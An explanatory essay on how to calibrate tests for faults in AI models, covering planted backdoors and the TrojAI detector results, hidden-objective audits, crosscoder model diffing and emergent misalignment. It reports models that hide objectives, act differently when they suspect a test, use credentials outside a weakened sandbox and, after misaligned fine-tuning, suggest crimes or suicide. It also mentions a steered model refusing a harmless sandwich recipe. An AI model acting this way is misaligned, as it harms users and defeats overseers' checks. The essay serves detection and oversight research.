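Doctors evaluate a diagnostic test by trying it on people who have a disease (cases) and people who don't (controls). AI researchers can't get either group from a panel of ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain which of the models are sound. But they can create both groups by training some networks normally and planting a fault in others.

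Results on the two groups give a test's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of faulty networks that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound networks that it flags. Someone who gets an alarm about a new model needs a third number, the predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct. It also depends on how common the fault is:

$$\text{predictive value}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

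Here s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and p the share of models with the fault. Suppose s is 99% and f is 1%. If half the models are faulty, 99% of the test's alarms are correct. Now suppose only one model in 1,000 is faulty. Among 100,000 models, the test catches 99 of the 100 faulty ones but also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are correct, or about 9%.

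Such an alarm is still worth following up, since it raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to 9%. An alarm from a second test with the same error rates would raise it to about 91%, if the two tests' errors are independent.

### An outlier score for backdoors

The fault researchers have planted most often is the backdoor. In an early demonstration, an image classifier classified traffic signs correctly but misclassified a stop sign as another sign when a small visual trigger appeared on it.

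Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, looks for backdoors by comparing the labels within a single network. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, a 2022 review, explains that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's chosen label. Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network give each label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the rest, that change may be a planted trigger. The other labels serve as controls, so the method needs no reference population.

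To decide what counts as much smaller, *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives an anomaly index:

$$A=\frac{|L_{\min}-\text{median}(L)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

L is the list of sizes, one for each label, and MAD is the median distance of these sizes from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Suppose seven labels need changes of size 20, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the index is 80/14.8, or 5.4. If the smallest change were 70 instead of 20, the index would be 2.02, still just above the usual cut-off of 2.

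An index above 2 does not by itself mean that a model is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, although the review states that it does. The cut-off reflects how rarely one label in a clean network would be that far from the median, but the probability of a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. A network also has many labels, so the problem of multiple tests arises again. If the sizes in a clean network follow a bell curve, the chance that at least one is more than two standard deviations below the middle is 21% for 10 labels and 63% for 43, the number of classes in a widely used dataset of German traffic signs.

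Later researchers set their own cut-offs. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which looks for backdoors in game-playing agents, uses 4. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) uses 7 with a related score. Its method caught every attack tried except two with a subtle trigger called WaNet and one that changes every label. A cut-off of 7 should produce far fewer false alarms than 2, but researchers need a large set of clean networks to measure how many.

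### Nineteen thousand networks

The TrojAI programme built sets of networks known to be sound or faulty. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020 to develop ways to find backdoors, which it calls trojans, in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 networks, roughly half of them poisoned. They include image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and the largest have 9 billion parameters. The competing teams trained their detectors on one part of each set, and the US standards agency NIST tested the detectors on networks the teams never saw.

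A badly trained network also mislabels images, so the organisers chose clean networks with high accuracy as controls. They made these networks as resistant as was practical to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors in a network without a backdoor. This made the comparison cleaner, but the controls were more accurate and resistant than many networks in real use, so false-positive rates may be higher outside the programme.

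Two kinds of detector did best. Weight analysis computes statistics from a network's weights and trains a classifier to tell clean networks from poisoned ones. Trigger inversion reconstructs a possible trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. Reese and colleagues report results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares one weight-analysis method with trigger inversion on five of the test sets:

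| Task | Networks in the test set | AUC, weight analysis | AUC, trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation game | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Navigation game with random obstacles | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

A detector with a high AUC can still have a low predictive value. If the scores of clean and poisoned networks follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.93 catches only about 41% of poisoned networks when its cut-off allows 1% false positives. If one network in 1,000 is poisoned, about 4% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

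The test sets are also too small to establish a low false-positive rate. A detector would have to examine about 300 clean networks without a false alarm before researchers could be 95% confident that its rate is below 1%. The largest TrojAI test set, made up of networks that classify the sentiment of a text, had 252 clean networks. If one network in 1,000 is faulty, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for even half of the alarms to be correct. Confirming that rate would take about 3,000 clean networks.

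### What carries over to new networks

The lack of shared coordinates described earlier complicates weight analysis, because networks that start from different random weights order their neurons differently. One TrojAI method therefore sorts the weights in each layer by value before comparing networks. On digit classifiers trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

Sorting had the opposite effect on traffic-sign classifiers fine-tuned from existing models. The AUC for one design fell from 1.0 to 0.80, presumably because networks with a common ancestor already share coordinates and sorting discards that information.

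Detectors built for one task often did poorly even on similar tasks. Reese and colleagues ran the detectors from three successive image-classification rounds on the networks from all three. One team's detectors for the second of these did well on that round, and some did well on the first, but none did well on the third. The team's later detectors worked on a wider range of networks.

Within a round, many detectors worked well despite changes in a network's design or source data, but they were extremely sensitive to other details, such as the learning rate, the length of training and the kind of trigger. The teams had to do significant further work to move from images to language. A detector's error rates therefore describe one population of networks, much as a reference interval describes one population of people. An examiner may not know enough about how a new model was trained to tell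 whether it belongs to that population.

Weight analysis also became less accurate as networks grew, with the data and type of trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in a large network can consist of many tiny changes, while one in a small network requires fewer, larger changes that are easier to detect.

### Perfect scores on language models

Some of TrojAI's best results came from its first round with large language models, where several detectors reached an AUC of 1. One of them, BAIT, searches for the text that a backdoor makes the model produce, rather than for the trigger. Training a model on a fixed response makes each word in the response a strong cue for the next. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. On 125 language models, about half of them poisoned, BAIT had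 an AUC of 0.98, while five older methods adapted to the task averaged 0.61.

The perfect scores come from a test set of only 12 models. If half of them were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms in the test could still have a false-positive rate of up to 39%.

The planted backdoors were also unusually easy to find. One trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer", was repeated so often during fine-tuning that a poisoned model always completed the phrase after the word "mercury". The organisers later used subtler behaviour, such as a correct answer that drifts into an advertisement for an invented product.

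They had also admitted a poisoned model to the first round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later tried the four best detectors on 12 leftover models with less reliable triggers. All four had been perfect on the original set, but their scores on the leftover models varied widely, and the worst was roughly at the level of guessing. The result was more encouraging in an earlier round on question answering, where weaker triggers lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Medical researchers have long known that a test tends to look better when the cases are severe and the controls are very healthy, an effect they call spectrum bias.

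TrojAI researchers also tested interpretability tools. Probes detected backdoor behaviour in language models, often best in the early to middle layers. Researchers had trouble isolating a backdoor's features with sparse autoencoders unless they used labelled examples, which an examiner with a new model would lack.

### A healthy range for weights

TrojAI's weight detectors had to learn from labelled networks. WeightWatcher, a software tool based on work by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, instead compares each layer with a fixed range and needs no test data or faulty examples.

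The tool takes a layer's weight matrix W and computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which show how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. In a layer with random weights, the eigenvalues stay within a limited band. Training typically pushes some of them far beyond it, which creates a long tail. WeightWatcher fits this tail with a power law,

$$\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$$

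where ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues of size λ. The exponent α gives the slope of the tail on a logarithmic plot. If α is 2, the density falls to a quarter each time λ doubles. If α is 4, it falls to a sixteenth, so very large eigenvalues are much rarer.

According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), the theory behind the tool treats an exponent between 2 and 4 as a sign of good training. A value below 2 suggests overfitting, and a value above 4 suggests a layer that is still nearly random. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports that nearly all the layers in Martin and Mahoney's survey of public image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, had exponents between 2 and 5. A layer with an exponent of 4.5 would therefore be under-trained according to the theory, even though that value is ordinary among the surveyed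 networks.

To score a whole network, the 2019 work combines the layers:

$$\hat\alpha=\sum_l \alpha_l\,\log\lambda_l^{\max}$$

The sum runs over layers, and λₗᵐᵃˣ is a layer's largest eigenvalue. The work uses this score to predict trends in test accuracy across public models. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) followed networks through training and also found that lower scores go with higher accuracy. Test accuracy provides an outside check on the range, as tissue examined after death does for brain scans. Most other baselines proposed for neural networks lack such a check.

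Later work shows that the exponent is harder to interpret across different networks. *Greedy Ordering of Layer Weight Matrices in Transformers Improves Translation* (2023) notes that a power law with a cut-off at the upper end, which has a second parameter besides the exponent, fits at least as well. In 2021, Martin and Mahoney analysed models from a public contest and found that measures of the tail's shape predicted accuracy well among networks of the same depth, but poorly when they pooled different architectures. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, showed that the ratio of a matrix's rows to its columns also biases the estimate, so two equally well-trained layers can have different exponents.

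The range is also meant to detect poor training, which is only one kind of fault. A backdoored network can be accurate and well trained by every ordinary measure. Mahoney also belonged to a TrojAI team that searched for backdoors using eigenvalues and other weight statistics, and trained its classifiers on networks labelled as clean or poisoned.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A backdoor needs a trigger, but a model could also pursue an unwanted aim in all its work. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted such an aim, as Wu and Che later did with their dessert brand. They used invented documents to teach a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One document might claim that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model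 to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others it had only read about.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders and searches through the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model. The exercise showed that an audit can succeed, but all four teams examined the same altered model, so it could not show how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a normal model that had none.

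*AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The models do not reveal the behaviour when asked directly. Researchers can compare auditing tools across these many cases, and some tools that worked well alone did not help an automated investigator. But all 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the set can measure sensitivity but not the false-positive rate. Adding unaltered models and models fine-tuned on something harmless would fix this with little extra work, provided the auditors did not know which were which.

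### Working back from symptoms

Researchers can also create faults by damaging a working model. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set parts of the weights to zero in five language models from three families, each with about 1 billion parameters. They scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, and used intact models and human texts for comparison. Similar damage produced similar symptoms across the model families, but the mix of symptoms was largely unlike that in human patients. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms.

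In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) damaged one model in 4,840 ways and trained a second network to infer the location and severity of the damage from the first model's picture-naming errors. Applying the inferred damage to an undamaged copy reproduced the errors in 81.4% of cases, but the method could locate the damaged layer only roughly. Different faults can evidently produce much the same behaviour, so an examiner who sees only a model's behaviour may not be able to tell which part to inspect.

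### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults are useful for calibration only if they resemble faults that arise naturally. TrojAI found that clean networks can learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker could exploit some of these much as they would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities.

In nine of the first twelve rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean networks were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams. In some rounds these networks had undergone stronger training against adversarial examples than the other clean networks, and in some they came disproportionately from one source of data. This suggests that different detectors tend to make mistakes on the same networks. If so, a second test would add less than the calculation above assumes. The overlap isn't complete, since combinations of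 detectors from several teams did better than combinations from one team.

The frequent false alarms don't prove that these networks had real weaknesses. In a separate experiment, the evaluators searched for small patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers err consistently. They found such patches for both clean and poisoned networks, but the natural weaknesses were less reliable than planted triggers, which the organisers had designed to work almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the programme's scores. However, the evaluators ran this experiment on a round in which at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged only one of 108 clean networks, so it is weak evidence about the round with the most such mistakes, where the figure was 36 of 252.

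Unplanned faults can also look different from a patch or a phrase. The evaluators trained a classifier on unpoisoned satellite images and found that its error rate on military facilities differed sharply for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. They had searched many time windows and reported the most extreme, but the difference was about 14 standard errors, far too large for the search to explain. They suggested that future work check whether detectors raise more false alarms on networks with stronger weaknesses of this kind.

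## Is a model's own earlier version a better baseline?

Comparing a model with its own earlier version avoids two of the problems with a panel. Researchers don't need to collect a population of healthy models, and the two versions share coordinates. Fine-tuning starts from the earlier weights and usually changes them only a little, so position 1415 in one version corresponds to position 1415 in the other. Old scans help doctors in a similar way, because a spot on the lung that has looked the same for ten years is less worrying than one that was absent last year.

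Researchers call this approach model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. A programmer who has to approve an update reads the 50 new lines rather than all one million (Anthropic, *A “diff” tool for AI*, 2026). Because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, Minder, Dumas and colleagues expect its effects to be limited and easier to understand than a whole model (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025).

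### How a crosscoder compares two versions

The best-known tool for this is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. It works like the reference feature atlas, but with a base model and its chat version (the one fine-tuned for conversation) instead of a panel. Each feature j again has a single strength, fⱼ, and a separate direction d in each version, so the lengths of the two directions show how much each version uses the feature. Researchers summarise them as

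$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

A Δ of 0.5 means that both versions use the feature equally, 0 means that only the base model uses it, and 1 means that only the chat model does. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning that the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction.

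### Features that only look new

The original crosscoder kept its descriptions short with a penalty on strength and length, like the one in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries:

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make an old feature look new in two ways.

Shrinkage is one way a crosscoder can make a shared feature look like a product of fine-tuning. Suppose a feature always has a strength of 1 when it is active, and its true length is 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model. For a true length c, training minimises (c − n)² + λn over the learned length n, which gives n = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 2, the chat direction shrinks from 3 to 2 and the base direction from 1 to 0. The true Δ is 0.83, but the crosscoder gives 1, as if the base model lacked the feature.

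The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a concept shared by both models into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. If the concept has a length of 1 in both models, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 units of penalty for each unit of strength, and the separate pair adds the same amount. The crosscoder may therefore make it look as if one concept disappeared and another emerged when nothing changed. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with directions that pointed exactly the same way.

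To detect both errors, they took each supposedly new feature's chat direction and found the multiple β of it that best fitted each model's real activations. The ratio

$$\nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

is near 0 if the feature really is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example it is 1/3, which shows that the base model has the feature too. Minder and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for the part of the base activation that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. Decoupling leaves traces in the reconstructed part and shrinkage in the missed part.

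They tried this on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. With the original crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared to be chat-only, but most of them failed the test. Most of the chat-only features found with a variant called BatchTopK passed. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, averaged over a batch of inputs, and sets the rest to zero. This replaces the penalty on length, which caused the shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because a pair of duplicate features takes up two of the limited places where a shared feature would take one.

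The improvement also showed in the model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. They split the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 highest-Δ features into two halves by Δ. Adding the higher half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, while adding the lower half closed only 6%. In the original crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half.

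Many of the genuine features have clear functions. One responds when a user states something false, another responds when a user asks about the model's own feelings, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

Even the improved crosscoder misses a lot. Over whole responses, all its features together closed 59% of the gap, and the part of the activations it could not reconstruct closed slightly more. Crosscoders also tend to underrepresent differences, because a shared feature helps reconstruct both models but takes only one place in the dictionary. The same researchers therefore trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat model's activations minus the base model's, which removes what the two versions share before training starts. Its features closed 88% of the gap.

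### A diff that found the cause of a fault

OpenAI used a simpler kind of diff to investigate emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad material makes it behave badly in general. For example, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o share its coordinates, so the team could use the same autoencoder before and after fine-tuning without having to match features. They gave both versions 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features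 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour.

The most effective feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned versions. The team also fine-tuned control versions on correct advice. The change in this feature alone separated the misaligned versions from the sound ones without error.

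The size of the change in a feature's activity was a poor guide to its importance. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increase in activity, and another of the final ten ranked 573rd. If the researchers had read only the top of the list and not tested the features by steering, they could easily have attributed the behavior to a harmless one.

The diff also showed a change before the model misbehaved. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the model still scored 0% on the test of misbehaviour, but the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, Wang and colleagues had chosen this feature because they already knew about the misbehaviour. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, toxic persona and three features for sarcasm were still among the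 top 100. But they needed the known misbehaviour to find out which of the 100 mattered. They call their case relatively straightforward because they knew about the misbehaviour in advance and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

### Narrow training is unusually easy to read

Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces even in a model's response to unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) covers 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whose fine-tuning was known to the researchers. Twenty had been trained on false facts, such as ones about baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six had been trained to play a game in which they hid a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats.

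The researchers ran each model and its earlier version on 10,000 ordinary web texts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the result at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i)-h^{\text{earlier}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

The researchers didn't need a sparse autoencoder. They converted each average difference into the tokens it made most likely, and 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were about the subject of the fine-tuning. They also added the difference back into the fine-tuned model to exaggerate its effect. When they asked the model with a preference for cats for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

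They then gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been trained on. With five questions to the models, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The success rates for the specific details were 30% with the results and 1% without them.

Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, which limits how far these numbers generalize. The researchers suspect the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by favouring cakes in every context. When they replaced the activation along the difference direction with the earlier version's, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning texts, as this explanation implies, but improved on ordinary text in two of the three models tested. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning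 texts weakened the traces considerably, and the agent largely failed when the amounts were equal. In one small Llama model, though, the added text also weakened the false belief itself.

So a tool that works well on planted faults may do much worse on faults that arise in broad training. This is a form of the spectrum bias in the TrojAI tests, and it also applies to OpenAI's misaligned models and possibly to Wu and Che's dessert-promoting models. Researchers can make planted faults more realistic by mixing as much unrelated text into the training data as possible while checking that the fault survives.

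### Diffing unrelated models

Many new models have no earlier version with the same design. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore adapted the crosscoder to compare unrelated models. These models lack the advantage of shared coordinates, so the crosscoder has to learn how their activations correspond. They also split text into different tokens, so the researchers first have to match stretches of text between them.

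Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, which is a particular problem here. Even in the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama, Qwen's direction made up an average of 11% of the two directions' combined length. Jiralerspong and Bricken split the dictionary into three sections, one for each model and one shared. Their crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations only from that model's section and the shared one, so a feature in Llama's section has no direction in Qwen.

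The new design's drawback is that it has exclusive sections even when the models don't differ. On artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, it recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because later checks can remove them but can't recover features that the search missed.

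As one such check, they steered Qwen by turning the Chinese Communist Party feature up and down over 30 prompts, and another AI model rated the answers. Turning it up produced propaganda, and turning it down led Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. The matching intervention in Llama had almost no effect. The American exceptionalism feature in Llama had a clear effect only when turned up. They also fitted a linear map between the models without using the crosscoder and tried to carry each feature across, but the effects of these political features did not transfer.

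Earlier research had led them to expect political features. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found a feature they had not expected, which controls GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. When they turned the feature down, the model tried to reproduce song lyrics but mostly made them up. When they turned it up, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

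In five runs with different seeds or section sizes, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature appeared four times. Narrower features, such as one for the sovereignty of Taiwan, appeared only two or three times. An examiner who trains a single crosscoder could therefore miss a real difference.

False leads are a bigger problem. Anthropic cautions that one diff can produce thousands of features unique to a model, of which only a small fraction may matter for safety. Jiralerspong and Bricken agree that most of the unique features they found don't reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. A feature can also count as unique when both models represent the same concept. Llama may represent alignment with the Communist Party, for example, but have no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. To estimate how many unique features the method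 produces by default, researchers could apply it to two copies of one model trained from different seeds.

### Comparing what the models write

Some differences are visible without looking inside either model. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected pairs of answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model described how the answers in each pair differed, and software grouped the descriptions that recurred. The other method passed the answers through a separate "reader" model and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more common in one model's answers. On 500 new prompts, the two methods' claims were about equally accurate, but the language model's descriptions were easier to use. For example, it described a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as organising information in tables, while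 the sparse autoencoder found features for vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

This result is weaker evidence against crosscoders than it may seem, because neither method examined the activations of the models being compared. It does set a standard for them, which is that a crosscoder that takes 100 million pairs of activations to train should reveal something a careful reader of the answers would miss.

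In one test case, both methods failed on a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to assume that its user is a woman, and reported shorter and poorer answers instead. The assumption never appeared in the answers to those prompts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried the same model with an AI agent that writes its own prompts, and also found only side effects, such as less formatting. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

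The DeepMind team also ran two tests of the agent. In the first, the agent compared a model with itself and rarely reported a difference falsely. In the second, the team introduced subtle changes, such as answers about 10% longer or different indentation in computer code. An agent that could compare the altered model with the original almost always did better than one that saw only the altered model. An answer that is 10% longer looks ordinary to an agent that doesn't know the original length.

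### Comparisons in system cards

Developers have begun to include such comparisons in their safety reports. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section on "internals based diffing" during training. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used it to track the emergence of behaviour related to awareness of being tested.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, compares the finished model with its predecessors. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of simulated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and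 less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives figures from a separate behavioural test. In that test, the models worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and could use files or credentials left outside it.

| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for test awareness | Scenarios in which the model used files or credentials outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
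| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |

The sandbox results have to be read alongside the awareness scores. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its improvement in the sandbox may not carry over to ordinary use, and Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.2's suspicions make its behaviour harder to predict. But Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have nearly the same awareness score and very different sandbox results, so awareness as measured in the audits doesn't explain that difference. The models may, however, have been more or less suspicious in the sandbox than in the audits.

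Readers will also find it hard to tell how unusual 43% is. The card lists one more predecessor, Opus 5, at 32%. If the four models differed only by chance, the newest would still have the highest score one time in four. The seven-point gap would be more convincing if readers knew how much the score varies when Anthropic repeats the audit on a single model. They also can't compare the 43% with the 7.6% reported for Mythos Preview, because that figure counted individual turns, not whole transcripts. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

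### Faults that were already there

Like repeated scans of one patient, a diff shows only what has changed, so it can miss faults that were already in the earlier version. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned both the ordinary GPT-4o and an internal version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before any training on bad advice, the internal version already scored 7% for misalignment, partly because it suggested suicide to vulnerable users without being asked. The team had not known about this behaviour. With this model as the baseline, the behaviour would have counted as normal, and a diff would have shown it only if later training made it stronger or weaker.

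Even when a diff finds a change, the features behind it may already have existed in the earlier version. The toxic persona feature came from a dictionary trained on pretraining text, and fine-tuning made it more active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models and found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. They traced the features responsible to web pages about villains and domination in a collection of pretraining text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant directions in a model before anyone had fine-tuned it to misbehave. Minder and colleagues point out that crosscoders can't distinguish a truly new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

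Researchers could choose an older reference, such as the base model or an early stage of pretraining. But the further back they go, the more has changed for harmless reasons, and compared with the random starting weights, everything the model has learned is new. At some point they have to trust an earlier version for reasons other than its similarity to a still earlier one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One of them is the company's experience with its previous models, which is only as strong an argument as the evidence that those models were sound.

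## Does normal mean healthy, and is a baseline needed at all?

Comparing a new model with a panel of models or an earlier version can show whether it resembles them, but not whether they were sound. Doctors face the same problem when they infer that a trait is healthy because most people have it. It isn't obvious what justifies this inference, and philosophers of medicine have argued about it for about fifty years.

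### Health as typical function

Christopher Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, tried to justify that step without appealing to values. Boorse starts with a reference class, a group of organisms that share one functional design, which in practice means members of a species of the same sex and roughly the same age. The normal function of a part, such as a liver, is whatever it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that class. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency, and a disease is an internal state that reduces some function below that level. Boorse concedes that the exact cut-off is a convention.

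This definition concerns how well a part works, so it suits neural networks better than one based on anatomy would. A distance runner's heart is statistically odd, but it does its job unusually well, so Boorse counts it as healthy. For traits like blood group, Boorse counts any of several alternatives as normal. The small networks that learned to combine shuffles are similar, because a network can use any of several representations and still answer correctly.

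The word "ready" also matters, because a haemophiliac who is never injured still has a disease: their blood would fail to clot if it had to. A model with a backdoor is much like this until its trigger appears. Boorse also separates diseases from things that can lead to them. An appendix can become inflamed, but having one is not a disease. A feature for deception may be more like an appendix than appendicitis, since a model probably needs such a feature to follow a detective novel.

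### Who picks the reference class?

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, accepts most of Boorse's account but denies that it is free of values. Suppose doctors treated very heavy drinkers as a reference class. Damaged livers would be typical of that class, so they would count as healthy under Boorse's definition. Boorse needs a reason to allow classes based on age and sex but not on drinking, and "drinkers are ill" can't be the reason, because illness is what the definition is supposed to explain. Kingma looks for some other fact that would justify the distinction and finds none. For example, a rule that allowed any recognisable natural group with a common genetic cause would also allow people with Down's syndrome as a reference class.

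Kingma points out that whether homosexuality counts as a disease on Boorse's theory depends on whether sexual orientation may define a reference class. Kingma grants that once the class is chosen, the rest is a factual matter, but the choice itself reflects what people value.

*Health and Reference Classes* (2020) replies that the charge of circularity demands too much of a scientific method. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) agrees with Kingma, arguing that doctors do adjust their reference classes using what they already believe about health, for instance when they diagnose low bone density in children. *Current Dilemmas in Defining the Boundaries of Disease* (2017) objects that the theory gives too little guidance on where a condition such as chronic kidney disease begins.

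With language models the choice is harder, because there is no biology to suggest a default. A model that never refuses a request is normal among base models but alarming among commercial assistants. What is normal also depends on architecture and size, as the attention sinks and the larger Qwen models showed. The versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI fine-tuned into misalignment are a counterpart to the heavy drinkers. The toxic persona feature was unusually active in all of them, so any one would look normal among the others. A researcher who collects fine-tuned models from public websites could assemble a similar group by accident, because they may not know what data the models were trained on.

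A baseline also needs a fixed set of inputs. Hausman (2014), who defends a revised version of Boorse's theory, describes a part as pathological when it works unusually badly in a "benchmark environment". Anthropic found signs of test awareness far more often in simulated audits than in coding sessions, so a measurement from one setting can't serve as the norm for the other.

### What is a language model for?

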